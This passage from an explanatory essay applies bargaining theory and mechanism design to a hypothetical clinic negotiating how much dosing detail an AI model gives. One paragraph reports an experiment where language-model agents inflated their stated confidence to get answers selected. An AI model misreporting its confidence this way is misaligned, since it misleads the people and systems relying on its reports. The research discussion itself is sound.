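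- 1 − u(b)/u(a) ≤ 1 − v(a)/v(b)
- v(a)/v(b) ≤ u(b)/u(a)
- u(a)v(a) ≤ u(b)v(b)

The party whose offer has the smaller product therefore concedes. Moving to the setting with the largest product is always a big enough concession, so neither party ever has to go past it. The parties keep conceding until their offers meet, which can only happen at that setting.

The argument assumes that the parties can see the whole list of settings. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, point out that parties who consider only small moves can get stuck at a setting whose product is larger than its neighbours' but not the largest overall. This can't happen if both utilities are concave, meaning that each further step away from a party's favourite setting hurts it at least as much as the last. Both of the clinic's utilities are concave.

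Dias and Vetschera also find two oddities in the reasoning behind Z. Each party worries that the other will quit, although neither is considering it, and each treats its current offer as final, although both expect to go on bargaining. In Dias and Vetschera's own version, a party expects the talks to end somewhere between the two current offers, and a more confident party expects an outcome closer to its own offer. Equally confident parties still reach the Nash solution. Otherwise they reach a weighted version of it, with weights that depend only on the ratio of their confidence levels. In the clinic, on a continuous scale, the outcome is x = 0.8 if the patients are twice as confident as the pharmacists and x = 0.5 if the reverse is true, although everyone's preferences over dosing detail are the same in both cases. If the negotiators are programs, their confidence is a by-product of how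 someone built them, and it would be hard to defend a dosing policy on that basis.

### Ties and refusals

With utilities x and 1−x, the two middle settings have the same product of utilities, so Zeuthen's rule leaves them tied. The first round goes as before. In the second, the offers are 2/3 and 1/3 and both Z values are 0.5, so both parties concede. Patients now propose 1/3 and pharmacists 2/3, each side is happy with the other's proposal, and a coin flip decides between them. If the clinic uses a turn order instead of a coin, whoever has to concede first at this point loses, as under the one-step strategy. A fifth setting at 1/2 would remove this tie.

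The coin also gives each side a reason to cheat. If pharmacists know that patients will follow the rule and concede, the pharmacists can stand still and get x = 1/3 for certain, which is worth 0.667 to them, compared with an average of 0.5 from the coin. Patients can reason in the same way, and if both stand still, the clinic withdraws the assistant. Endriss compares this to the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. The usual fix is for both parties to randomise at the last step, with probabilities chosen so that neither can gain by changing its behaviour. In the clinic, each party would concede with probability 2/3. Both would then refuse one time in nine, leaving the clinic without an assistant, and each side's average utility would fall from 0.5 to 0.444.

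Refusing to concede looks less attractive when there is no tie. With the original utilities and offers at 2/3 and 1/3, pharmacists have the lower Z and should concede. If they refuse while patients stick to the rule, nobody concedes, so the talks fail and the pharmacists get 0 instead of 0.577. For this reason, Endriss describes the strategy as "almost" stable, with the tie as the only critical case.

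That stability is fairly weak, because the patients' refusal to concede is close to an empty threat. Patients who knew that the pharmacists' program would never move past 1/3 would do better to accept 1/3 than to lose the assistant. This last round therefore has another equilibrium, in which the pharmacists refuse and the patients give in, and Zeuthen's rule merely selects the other one. Harsanyi excludes the stubborn program by assuming that both sides follow the same strategy. A clinic that lets each group bring its own negotiator can't assume this, so it would have to write both programs itself or check that they follow the rule.

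Checking whether a party has followed the concession rule requires knowing both parties' utilities, and anyone who knows them can use a much shorter procedure. Each party proposes one setting, and the proposal with the larger product of the two parties' utilities wins, with ties settled by a coin toss. A best strategy for each party is to propose the setting it likes most among those with the largest product. Endriss notes that this procedure takes one round and is both stable and efficient, but asks why anyone would agree to use it. Parties who accept Harsanyi's assumptions have little reason to refuse, since the longer procedure would give them the same product.

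### Conceding by the clock or by imitation

Other strategies don't require knowing the opponent's utilities. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings developed several in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, for software that would represent departments and contractors of the telecoms company BT. They assumed that the parties keep their preferences and deadlines private.

A time-based tactic uses a party's own range of acceptable values, its deadline T and the time t. By time t the party has moved a fraction α of the way from its best value to its worst acceptable one. In one version,

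α(t) = κ + (1 − κ)(t/T)^(1/β)

where κ sets the opening offer and β the shape of the curve. A party with β well below 1 hardly moves until the deadline is near, a tactic known as Boulware. A party with β well above 1, a Conceder, gives most of its ground early. Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that replace the clock with another resource, such as the number of other parties available to deal with.

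In the clinic, the two sides agree roughly where their curves cross if κ is 0, if both accept anything from 0 to 1 by their deadlines, and if they exchange offers very often.

| Patients | Pharmacists | Agreed detail |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | β = 1 | 0.50 |
| β = 1/2 | β = 1 | 0.62 |
| β = 1/2 | β = 2 | 0.72 |
| β = 1, half the time | β = 1 | 0.33 |

The order of speaking hardly matters here, but none of these numbers changes when the pharmacists' utility changes from √(1−x) to 1−x. Preferences affect the result only through the direction each side wants to go and the worst value it would accept, and the curve and the deadline determine the rest.

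A party using an imitating tactic bases its concessions on the opponent's past offers. It can copy the size of the opponent's last concession, the percentage change, or the average percentage change over several rounds. This protects it from conceding to an opponent who doesn't concede. Two parties who copy each other's concessions exactly end up near the midpoint of their opening offers. If pharmacists open at 0, patients who open at 1 get about 0.5, while patients who open at 0.8 get about 0.4. One party has to concede first so that the other has something to imitate. Faratin and colleagues let a party mix tactics and change their weights during the negotiation, for instance by shifting from imitation to a time-based tactic as the deadline approaches.

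MiCRO, short for Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers, needs even less information. The program ranks all possible agreements from best to worst for itself. If it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, it proposes the next agreement on its list. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier one. It accepts any offer at least as good for itself as the worst offer it is ready to make. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) report in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* that it came second of 15 in the 2023 round of an annual competition for negotiating programs, without modeling its opponents.

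If both of the clinic's groups use MiCRO and patients make the first offer, the offers run 1, 0, 2/3, 1/3, and patients accept 1/3. If pharmacists make the first offer, the result is 2/3. These results match those of the one-step strategy, because MiCRO uses only rankings and the pharmacists rank the four settings the same way under both utilities. The competition rewards programs for the utility they win for their own side, so placing high in it isn't evidence that a strategy merges preferences well. MiCRO's designers present it as a benchmark for other strategies, not for deployment. Programs built on language models may not follow any of these rules, so researchers have to measure how they concede.

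### What counts as a concession to a group

With two parties, a concession is an offer that the other side prefers. With three or more, an offer can be better for one party and worse for another, so Endriss gives seven candidate definitions of a concession. He keeps the rest of the protocol, and the parties agree when one of them makes a proposal that every other party likes at least as much as its own. A definition avoids deadlock if at least one party can always make a concession that satisfies it until they all agree.

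| Concession | The new offer must | Guarantees an end | Avoids deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other party | Yes | No |
| Weak | be better for at least one other party | No | Yes |
| Pareto | be worse for no other party and better for at least one | Yes | No (see below) |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No |
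| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every agreement gives every party more than 0 |
| Egocentric | be worse for the party making it | Yes | Yes |

A party can make weak concessions forever by alternating between an offer that one opponent prefers and an offer that another prefers, because each switch counts as a concession. Under the other six definitions, each new offer a party makes ranks higher than its last on some fixed scale, so a party with finitely many possible offers eventually runs out.

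Strong concessions fail when one party is indifferent to the issue being negotiated. Suppose the clinic's receptionists join the talks and don't care about dosing detail. No offer can be better for them than the last, so neither patients nor pharmacists can make a strong concession, and the talks are stuck at the opening offers.

The original paper claimed to prove that Pareto concessions can deadlock, using an example with three agents and three possible agreements. Endriss withdrew the example in *Errata* and called the question open, because the third agent could make a Pareto concession by switching to the first agent's proposal. Endriss still maintained that strong concessions can deadlock, arguing that this switch is not a strong concession. But with the utilities printed in the paper, it is a strong concession, since both other agents gain. Strong concessions can nevertheless deadlock,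 as the receptionist example shows.

A small example appears to settle the open question, at least under the paper's stated rules. Patients, pharmacists and doctors are choosing among three draft policies, A, B and C. Patients rank them B, A, C, pharmacists C, B, A, and doctors A, C, B. Each group proposes its second choice, so patients propose A, pharmacists B and doctors C. No proposal satisfies everyone, and nobody can make a Pareto concession, because any switch by the patients would hurt the doctors, any switch by the pharmacists would hurt the patients, and any switch by the doctors would hurt the pharmacists.

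Groups may not usually open with their second choice, and three groups can't get stuck in this way as long as no group prefers another's current proposal to its own. But four groups can get stuck even when they all open with their favourites. This happens, for example, if they rank four drafts 1-2-3-4, 2-1-4-3, 3-4-1-2 and 4-3-2-1.

The utilitarian definition guarantees that bargaining ends without deadlock, but it adds up utilities that have no common scale, so rewriting the pharmacists' utilities in other units can change which of the patients' offers count as concessions. The egalitarian definition has the same problem. Parties also can't check each other's utilitarian concessions without revealing their utilities. Endriss finds that only strong concessions are easy to police, because if one is false, at least one party can see that it hasn't gained. However, a single indifferent group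 can block strong concessions. Weak and Pareto concessions can be checked if the parties report their gains honestly.

### Who concedes when there are several parties

Zeuthen's rule doesn't always work with more than two parties. A natural version calculates each party's Z from the offer that is worst for it, and the party with the lowest Z concedes. Endriss gives an example with three parties where this fails. The first party's proposal is worth 10 to itself and 9 to each of the others, whose own proposals are worth 10 to themselves but only 5 to each other. The first party must concede because its Z is 0.2 and the others' is 0.5, but no concession it could make would change anyone else's Z or raise its own. The talks stall even though the first party's proposal gives everyone at least nine tenths of their best outcome.

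In another extension, the party whose proposal has the smallest product concedes. With two parties this is the same as Zeuthen's rule, but with three it no longer guarantees an agreement with the largest product. In Endriss's example, one proposal gives the parties 5, 3 and 3, a product of 45, while the other two proposals each have a product of 80. The parties still settle on the first because it gives each of them at least as much as their own current proposal. Endriss acknowledges that the example is somewhat unrealistic, since two of the parties didn't open with their favourite proposals. The one-round procedure avoids this problem because each party submits a proposal and the one with the largest product wins, however many parties there are.

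Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues met a similar problem when they extended MiCRO to several opponents. The original strategy compares a party's number of offers with its single opponent's. They considered comparing it instead with the largest, average or smallest number among the opponents. If two parties use the largest number and a third barely concedes, the two keep conceding in reply to each other and may end up with a deal that is excellent for the third party and poor for both of them. The average can fail in the same way. The researchers therefore chose the smallest, so that a party never gets ahead of its least generous opponent. However, under this rule, one party who makes no new offers soon stops everybody else from making any.

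Even three cooperative parties could get stuck under this version. One party would keep accepting an old offer instead of making a new one, a second would keep rejecting it, and the others would wait for the first to move. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting each newly accepted offer as a concession, like a new proposal. In their experiments, the revised program outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions.

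## The fallback and the preferences that parties report

In the clinic example so far, both groups get 0 if the talks fail. Suppose instead that the pharmacists would keep a phone line for patients' questions, worth 0.5 to them. Only what they gain above 0.5 now counts, so the Nash solution maximises x(√(1−x) − 0.5). With s = √(1−x), this becomes (1 − s²)(s − 0.5), which peaks where 3s² − s − 1 = 0, at s = 0.768, or x = 0.411.

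The agreed level of detail has dropped from 0.667 to 0.411, though nobody's view of the assistant's replies has changed. Swapping the first speaker in Rubinstein's game changed the level by only 0.07 at δ = 0.9. The order test and the interest test both keep the fallback fixed, so neither would reveal the phone line's effect. To detect it, the clinic would have to change the fallback and run the talks again.

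Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why the fallback matters. First, a deal is only a contender if every party likes it at least as much as the fallback, which here rules out any x above 0.75. Second, a party that gains little from a deal is in a stronger bargaining position. At x = 2/3, the pharmacists gain only 0.077 over their phone line. Lowering x by 0.01 would raise their gain by 11% and cut the patients' gain by 1.5%, so the product of the gains would grow.

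This result is defensible because pharmacists with a decent alternative need the assistant less and might leave the talks if the deal ignored this. But the phone line is not evidence of how much dosing detail is good for patients. The result also gives the pharmacists a reason to set up the line just to improve their bargaining position, since their utility from the deal would rise by 0.19 even if no patient ever called.

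### Candidate fallbacks for an assistant

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash solution to advise a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, treating the theories as the bargainers. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if negotiations failed, and someone has to choose a fallback. Similarly, when programs negotiate for stakeholders, the designer decides what happens if the programs fail to agree.

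| If the talks fail | Patients get | Pharmacists get | Agreed detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service, and neither group has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| No service, but pharmacists keep a phone line | 0 | 0.5 | 0.411 |
| No service, but patients use another chatbot | 0.5 | 0 | 0.833 |
| The assistant refuses all dosing questions (x = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The current model stays, at x = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.837 | 0.3 |
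| The developer's default applies, at x = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.8 |
| A coin toss decides which group gets its way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.631 |

Refusal as the fallback favors the pharmacists, though it may look cautious and neutral. It gives them their best outcome without a deal, so no offer can improve on it.

Keeping the current model as the fallback has a similar effect. Any change would hurt one of the groups, so that group will refuse it. The Nash solution therefore returns the current setting, whatever it is, and favours the group that already likes it. Groups that negotiate over several requests at once, however, may find trades that both prefer. A developer's default works the same way, except that the developer picks the setting and might change it while the groups are still negotiating. Withdrawing the service favours the group with the better alternative.

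Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the coin toss the random dictator point. It leaves both groups something to gain from a deal, and neither can improve its fallback by building a phone line. The designer still has to choose the odds, and a fair coin gives the two groups equal weight.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a fallback that gives each party its worst outcome on the list of options, which in the clinic is 0 for both groups. Anyone who can add to the list can then move the fallback. Suppose someone adds a policy of giving doses without any safety warnings, worth 0 to patients and −1 to pharmacists. The agreed detail rises from 0.667 to 0.889, although neither group would choose the new policy. They also suggest taking the worst outcome only from the efficient options, which avoids this problem.

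### A moral parliament

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, encountered the problem when it built its Moral Parliament Tool. In this simulation, delegates divide money among up to 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Each delegate represents a worldview, which combines a moral outlook with an attitude to risk, and the user gives more delegates to the worldviews they find more plausible. The tool offers several decision methods, including Nash bargaining.

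One of the people behind the tool reported, in a discussion of John's (2025) *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, that the results of Nash bargaining were very sensitive to the default and that worldviews rarely struck a real bargain under plausible defaults. At first, the default let each worldview spend its own share of the budget. Most worldviews preferred this to any compromise because they could find a project that suited them well. A neutral default of zero did produce compromises, but many worldviews would rather have kept their own share. This is an informal account of one tool, but it fits Rethink Priorities' published results, in which Nash bargaining behaved very much like a method that lets each worldview spend its share.

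The same discussion includes an example with two worldviews and two options. Measured from the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. B wins because the product of its values is larger (4 × 6 = 24, compared with 2 × 10 = 20 for A). The worst possible outcome is 10,000 below the status quo for the first worldview and 2 below it for the second. Measured from there, the products are 10,002 × 12 for A and 10,004 × 8 for B, so A wins easily. The first worldview's gain is now so large under both options that the choice between them barely changes it in percentage terms, so the second worldview's preference in effect determines the result.

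### Outside options

An outside option, unlike a fallback, is what a party can get by choosing to walk out of the bargaining. The same phone line can serve as either, but a fallback and an outside option affect the result differently.

Suppose the software ends the talks with probability 1 − δ after each refusal, and the pharmacists then get a phone line worth 0.5. In equilibrium, each refusal multiplies their expected gain over 0.5 by δ, whereas before it multiplied their whole utility by δ. As δ approaches 1, the offers approach x = 0.411, the Nash solution with a fallback of 0.5.

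Now suppose that a random breakdown leaves both groups with nothing, and the pharmacists get the phone line only if they quit when answering an offer. With δ close to 1, they expect about 0.577 if they stay and would get 0.5 if they quit, so they stay and the agreed detail remains 2/3. If the line were worth 0.7 to them, they would quit unless offered at least that much. The patients would offer just enough to keep them, and the detail would settle at 0.51. If the pharmacists instead got 0.7 from a random breakdown, the detail would fall much further, to 0.267.

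A designer therefore needs to decide which of the two describes the phone line. For most clinics the second seems more natural, since talks between programs break down only if someone makes them. People may not follow the theory, however. In Weg and Zwick's experiment, an option to quit mattered even though in theory it should have been irrelevant.

A guaranteed minimum works like an outside option. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare while keeping each person above a floor, such as the welfare they would get from a model that picks replies at random. A floor changes the policy only if someone would otherwise fall below it. In their data on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot replies, three methods without floors, including the standard pooling of everyone's ratings, left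 some people worse off than random replies would. Floors limited this harm, but average welfare fell as the floors rose. A clinic that wants to protect both groups without rewarding the one with the better alternative could set a floor and leave the phone line out of the fallback.

### Misreporting attitudes to risk

If the clinic relies on the pharmacists' own estimate of what their phone line is worth, they can claim value for a line that doesn't exist. They can also misreport what they think of the assistant, and the Nash solution protects the clinic against only some of these lies.

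If the pharmacists' utility is (1−x)^r, the Nash solution is x = 1/(1 + r). Setting r = 1/2 gives the original square root, and r = 1 gives the straight line 1−x. Multiplying the pharmacists' utility by ten would still change only the units, but changing r changes the percentage by which extra detail lowers that utility, which moves the peak of the product of the utilities.

So pharmacists whose true r is 1/2 do better by reporting r = 1. The agreed detail falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and their true utility rises from 0.577 to 0.707. The clinic would find this hard to detect, because the pharmacists rank the settings the same way under both utilities. (An honest mistake in estimating r would move the result just as far.)

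*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) recounts the general result, which earlier economists proved for parties whose rankings are public and who can't claim to enjoy risk. Under the Nash solution, each party does best by reporting as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other party does. If they are dividing a single good, both report linear utilities and split it equally. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) gives an example that matches the clinic's numbers, in which the more risk-averse party's share rises from one third to one half.

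When the pharmacists report strategically, the clinic gets x = 1/2 whether their true utility is √(1−x) or 1−x. The Nash solution fails the interest test when the pharmacists supply the utilities, although it passed when the clinic knew them. A clinic that dislikes giving cautious groups a smaller share might welcome this result, but it could get the same result by announcing x = 1/2.

When Gómez also lets the parties claim to enjoy risk, neither has a single best report. If their claims rule out a well-defined Nash solution, a coin toss decides which of them gets everything. The efficient deals that can arise in equilibrium are those that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss. In the clinic, these are the deals with x from 0.5 to 0.75. A group that can commit to its report first gets the end of this range it prefers, so x would be 0.75 if patients went first and 0.5 if pharmacists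 did. The order therefore matters here, as it does when the parties make offers.

Which lie helps a party most also depends on what the parties are bargaining over. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a party when an agreement might leave it worse off than no deal, because a cautious party then needs better terms before it will accept. Pharmacists might be in this position if a dosing error by the assistant would be worse for them than having no assistant, and they could then gain by exaggerating their caution. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue more generally that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile. So the clinic can't correct the groups' reports by assuming that every group understates its caution.

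If the parties bargain over several goods, they can also lie about which goods they want. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this as a game in which each party chooses the utility it reports. Kıbrıs extended the analysis to public goods, which everyone shares, like the clinic's assistant. Under certain assumptions, if everyone reports linear utilities, the equilibrium matches a system in which each party pays its own price for the shared good, and true preferences still affect the result. But the parties in this model have a private good to pay with, while the clinic's groups have nothing to give in return for more or less detail.

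### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known result on bargaining with private information in 1983. A seller and a buyer each know privately what an item is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether the buyer values it more. No trading procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

- nobody gains by lying;
- nobody expects to lose by taking part;
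- they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, and only then;
- nobody else has to put in money.

Suppose the item is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. A procedure can make honest reporting each side's best strategy by basing each side's price on the other side's report. The buyer then pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so someone else has to supply the missing 0.4. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that meets the first three conditions loses money on average.

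The clinic's problem can take this form. Let the pharmacists' utility be 1−x, and let each group's fallback be private. Then x works like a price. Patients accept any x above their fallback, pharmacists accept any x below 1 minus theirs, and a worthwhile deal exists only if the two fallbacks add up to less than 1. If both fallbacks are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a worthwhile deal exists half the time. But under the procedure with the highest expected gains, the groups reach a deal only when their fallbacks add up to 0.75 or less, which happens 28% of the time. They miss only the least valuable deals, so they get 84% of the possible gains. They miss these deals because each group has a reason to overstate its fallback. If patients claim 0.6 and pharmacists claim 0.5, no x satisfies both, even if their true fallbacks are much lower.

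The theorem doesn't apply when everyone knows that both groups' fallbacks are 0. Any setting between 0 and 1 is then better for both groups than no deal, and a mediator who always announces x = 1/2 gets an efficient agreement without giving anyone a reason to lie. It is harder to get an agreement that responds to the parties' interests. Pharmacists want x as low as possible whatever their attitude to risk, so they will report whatever leads to the lowest x. A procedure that picks a single x, without gambles or payments, can therefore keep them honest only by ignoring what they say about risk.

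The theorem also assumes that the parties can refuse to take part. A developer who can impose a policy doesn't need to worry about groups holding out for a better deal, although the groups may still lie about what they want.

### Misreporting in fine-tuning

The same incentives arise in training. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied a provider that tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialisms. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores possible replies. The provider maximises the groups' total score, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. The paper proved that, without payments, a group can usually gain by misreporting. For example, a group that places some value on every reply can report an even lower score for its least favourite,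 which makes the tuned model less likely to produce that reply.

Researchers tested two simple lies using Llama-2 7B, an older open model. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the lying group a model it liked better. The researchers simulated the groups and chose from a fixed set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report, so the result is evidence that such lies can benefit a group, but not that real groups would tell them.

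Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, in which each group pays for the loss it causes the others. If the other groups' welfare would be 10 without the group and is 8 with it, the group pays 2. Its payoff then equals everyone's total welfare minus an amount it can't influence, so it does best by helping the provider maximise the true total. In the experiments, once the groups had to pay, they did better by reporting honestly than by telling either lie.

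Calculating the scheme's exact payments takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions of the model from partway through training, or stopping the extra runs early, but each shortcut gives up one of the scheme's guarantees. A bigger problem here is that the scheme needs an objective that adds up the groups' welfare, so it doesn't extend to the Nash solution. Taking logarithms would turn the Nash product into a sum, but the payments would then have to offset logarithms of utility, while the groups care about utility itself.

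Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also use charges to make raters report honestly. A clinic could hardly adopt either scheme, because it would be charging patients for influence over medical advice and favoring the groups that could most easily afford it.

Payments may work less well when language models report the preferences. VCG-style payments assume that each party has one fixed set of preferences, but a model's preferences change with its prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, as a result, for any such payments, some choice of prompts makes lying strictly better than honesty. This is a worst-case result, and a clinic could avoid part of the problem by fixing each model's prompt in advance.

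Even then, the programs might exaggerate. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models reported their confidence in an answer, first under neutral conditions and then when higher confidence could get the answer selected. Reported confidence rose by 0.218 on average, although the answer and the evidence stayed the same. Rewarding accurate confidence cut the increase to 0.070, but about half of the eligible agents still inflated their reports enough to cross the selection cutoff. A clinic that used such models to represent stakeholders would have reason to expect similar exaggeration, although the experiment tested reports of confidence rather than preferences.

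### Honest reports without payments

A strategyproof rule is one under which nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for such rules that don't use payments, which they consider often impractical. They first showed that under an existing method that maximises total welfare, a rater who disagrees with everyone else can take control of the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. Strategyproof rules can also lead to poor policies. In the worst case with k raters, the best policy is at least k times better for total welfare than the one such a rule picks.

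Their compromise method estimates what each rater wants and takes the median for each feature of the replies, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. If three raters want 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of some feature, the median is 0.5. If the third rater reports 9 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.5, but the average rises from 0.53 to 3.23. Using the median therefore removes most of the incentive to lie, if the policy can adjust each feature separately. But a median ignores how strongly people feel, and it can't settle a dispute between only two groups.

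Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler rule, random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives the reply that person would choose. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. They show that a single model can match the rule's average effect on each person by varying its replies. In the worst case, the rule loses almost all of the achievable welfare, for example when a few people care intensely and everyone else has a weak preference the other way. On four sets of real preferences, including the chatbot data, the loss was limited. In the clinic, random dictatorship is the inefficient coin toss between x = 0 and x = 1.

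They also find that ordinary training on pooled ratings is strategyproof if raters choose consistently and the training questions match those the model will later be asked. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who studied methods that estimate how strongly each person prefers a reply. With pooled ratings, people can only vote for one reply or the other, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it.

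*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead proposes adjusting the weight of each person's feedback over time, because paying mobile users for every answer would be costly. Such a scheme has to tell good feedback from bad, which may not be possible when people disagree about how much dosing detail is desirable.

### People without a representative

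All these schemes cover only people who submit a report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters represent the whole population. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary training already weights people differently through the choice of raters, so someone who never rates a reply has a weight of zero.

Suppose the relatives who look after the clinic's patients must deal with any dosing mistakes, and their utility is 1−x. If they join the talks with a fallback of 0, the Nash solution maximises x√(1−x)(1−x), and the agreed level of detail falls from 0.667 to 0.4. Leaving them out cuts their utility from 0.6 to 0.333. If having no assistant is worth 0.5 to them, the deal between patients and pharmacists leaves them worse off than no deal.

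Adding representatives can change the outcome even when they represent no new interest. If hospital and community pharmacists get separate seats, each with utility √(1−x), the agreed detail falls to 0.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prevent this with a weighted Nash solution, in which two identical parties with weights of 0.25 each have the same effect as one with a weight of 0.5. The clinic would then have to choose the weights openly, which seems better than letting them depend on how many organisations each side can form.

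A floor on utility can protect absent people without including them in the bargaining. If the clinic guarantees the relatives a utility of at least 0.5, patients and pharmacists can't agree on any x above 0.5, so the Nash solution is x = 0.5. If it guarantees 0.3, the floor has no effect. Either way, someone has to estimate the relatives' utility. The clinic shouldn't leave this to the patients or the pharmacists, who have the same reasons to misreport the relatives' preferences as they do their own.

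## Three or more parties: vetoes and control of the ballot

Rubinstein's game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium with two parties, but with three patient parties who must all agree, any division of the pie can be an equilibrium outcome.

Three groups can't divide the clinic's level of detail x into shares, so we change the example slightly. Suppose doctors join the talks and the clinic caps the length of each answer. Patients want the space for explanations, pharmacists for safety warnings, and doctors for advice on when to book an appointment. Each group's utility is its share of the space, and everyone gets 0 if the talks fail. The groups take turns proposing how to split the space, in the order patients, pharmacists, doctors, and an offer passes only if both other groups accept it.

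### Why any division can be an equilibrium

Avner Shaked found the strategies that produce this result, and Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, present them. Suppose δ = 0.9 and all three groups expect patients to get 10% of the space, pharmacists 10% and doctors 80%. Patients speak first and would like more. Waiting a round for 80% is worth only 0.72 to the doctors today, so patients might offer them 75%, leave pharmacists with 10% and keep 15%. Between two parties, an offer like this would upset the expected division. Among three, the following strategies prevent it:

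- While no proposer asks for more than its expected share, proposers offer the expected division and the others accept.
- If a proposer asks for more, everyone starts to expect that all the space will go to one of the other groups, chosen from those that the proposer offered less than half.
- That group refuses the offer, and in the next round it gets everything.

The patients' offer gives pharmacists 10%, so pharmacists become the group to reward. Getting the whole answer next round is worth 90% to them now, so they refuse the offer and the patients end up with nothing.

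Patients and doctors would then accept nothing because each expects that refusing would only lead to another round in which pharmacists get everything. A doctor who proposed to keep some space in that round would trigger the same punishment, with a new group rewarded. So no group can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the same argument works for any division the groups expect.

The punishment works because a proposer can't win over two opponents at once. An opponent can get at most the whole pie next round, which is worth δ today, so it accepts any offer above δ. With one opponent, a proposer can therefore always keep almost 1 − δ, but with two it would have to offer each more than δ, which is impossible once δ reaches one half.

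The clinic's groups probably wouldn't coordinate on such elaborate punishments, but the theory no longer rules out any outcome. If three programs settle on 10%, 10% and 80%, the result alone doesn't show whether it came from the groups' interests, the turn order or only the programs' predictions of each other's behavior.

### Strategies that ignore the past

The usual way to get one answer is to consider only stationary strategies, in which a party's offers and replies don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. This excludes Shaked's punishments, which require everyone to remember who asked for too much.

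Let a be the share a proposer keeps. The group that proposes next could refuse and keep a one round later, so it needs δa now. The remaining group would wait two rounds for its turn, so it needs δ²a. The three shares, a, δa and δ²a, add up to 1, so a = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

| δ | First proposer | Next in line | Last in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0.369 | 0.332 | 0.299 |
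| 0.99 | 0.337 | 0.333 | 0.330 |

As with two parties, the order of speaking matters less as δ approaches 1, and the division approaches the Nash solution of one third each.

Kultti and Vartiainen (2009), in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, cite a result that parties who dislike complicated strategies end up with stationary ones. A clinic could also get stationary strategies by giving its programs no record of earlier rounds. This wouldn't suit every negotiation method, since a program that imitates its opponents' concessions needs that record.

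Kultti and Vartiainen also found that, as the loss from delay shrinks to zero, stationary equilibria approach the Nash solution if the set of efficient agreements is smooth. Smoothness roughly means that any party can pass a little utility to the others in any proportion. In their counterexample, where the set is not smooth, two players divide a pie and a third is fully satisfied by any agreement. The Nash solution gives the two players half each, but the stationary equilibrium approaches a split of one third and two thirds.

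The indifferent player affects the result by taking up a turn. Suppose patients and pharmacists are again negotiating the level of dosing detail, with utilities x and √(1−x), and the indifferent receptionists propose after the pharmacists and before the patients. Pharmacists who refuse an offer from the patients can propose in the next round, but patients who refuse an offer from the pharmacists must wait for the receptionists to propose first. Waiting twice as long has the same effect as being half as patient, so the agreed detail tends to 0.5 instead of 2/3. If the order is reversed, it tends to 0.8.

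Setting δ close to 1 therefore removes the effect of who speaks first, but not always the effect of the seating order. The exact example has other stationary equilibria, but Kultti and Vartiainen point out that a slightly altered version has only one, which is close to the one described here. Drawing each proposer at random would remove the bias, because patients and pharmacists would then wait equally long on average.

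### Letting satisfied parties leave

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, changed the rules instead of restricting the strategies. Their game has a unique equilibrium because a party that accepts its share can take it and leave while the others keep bargaining over the rest.

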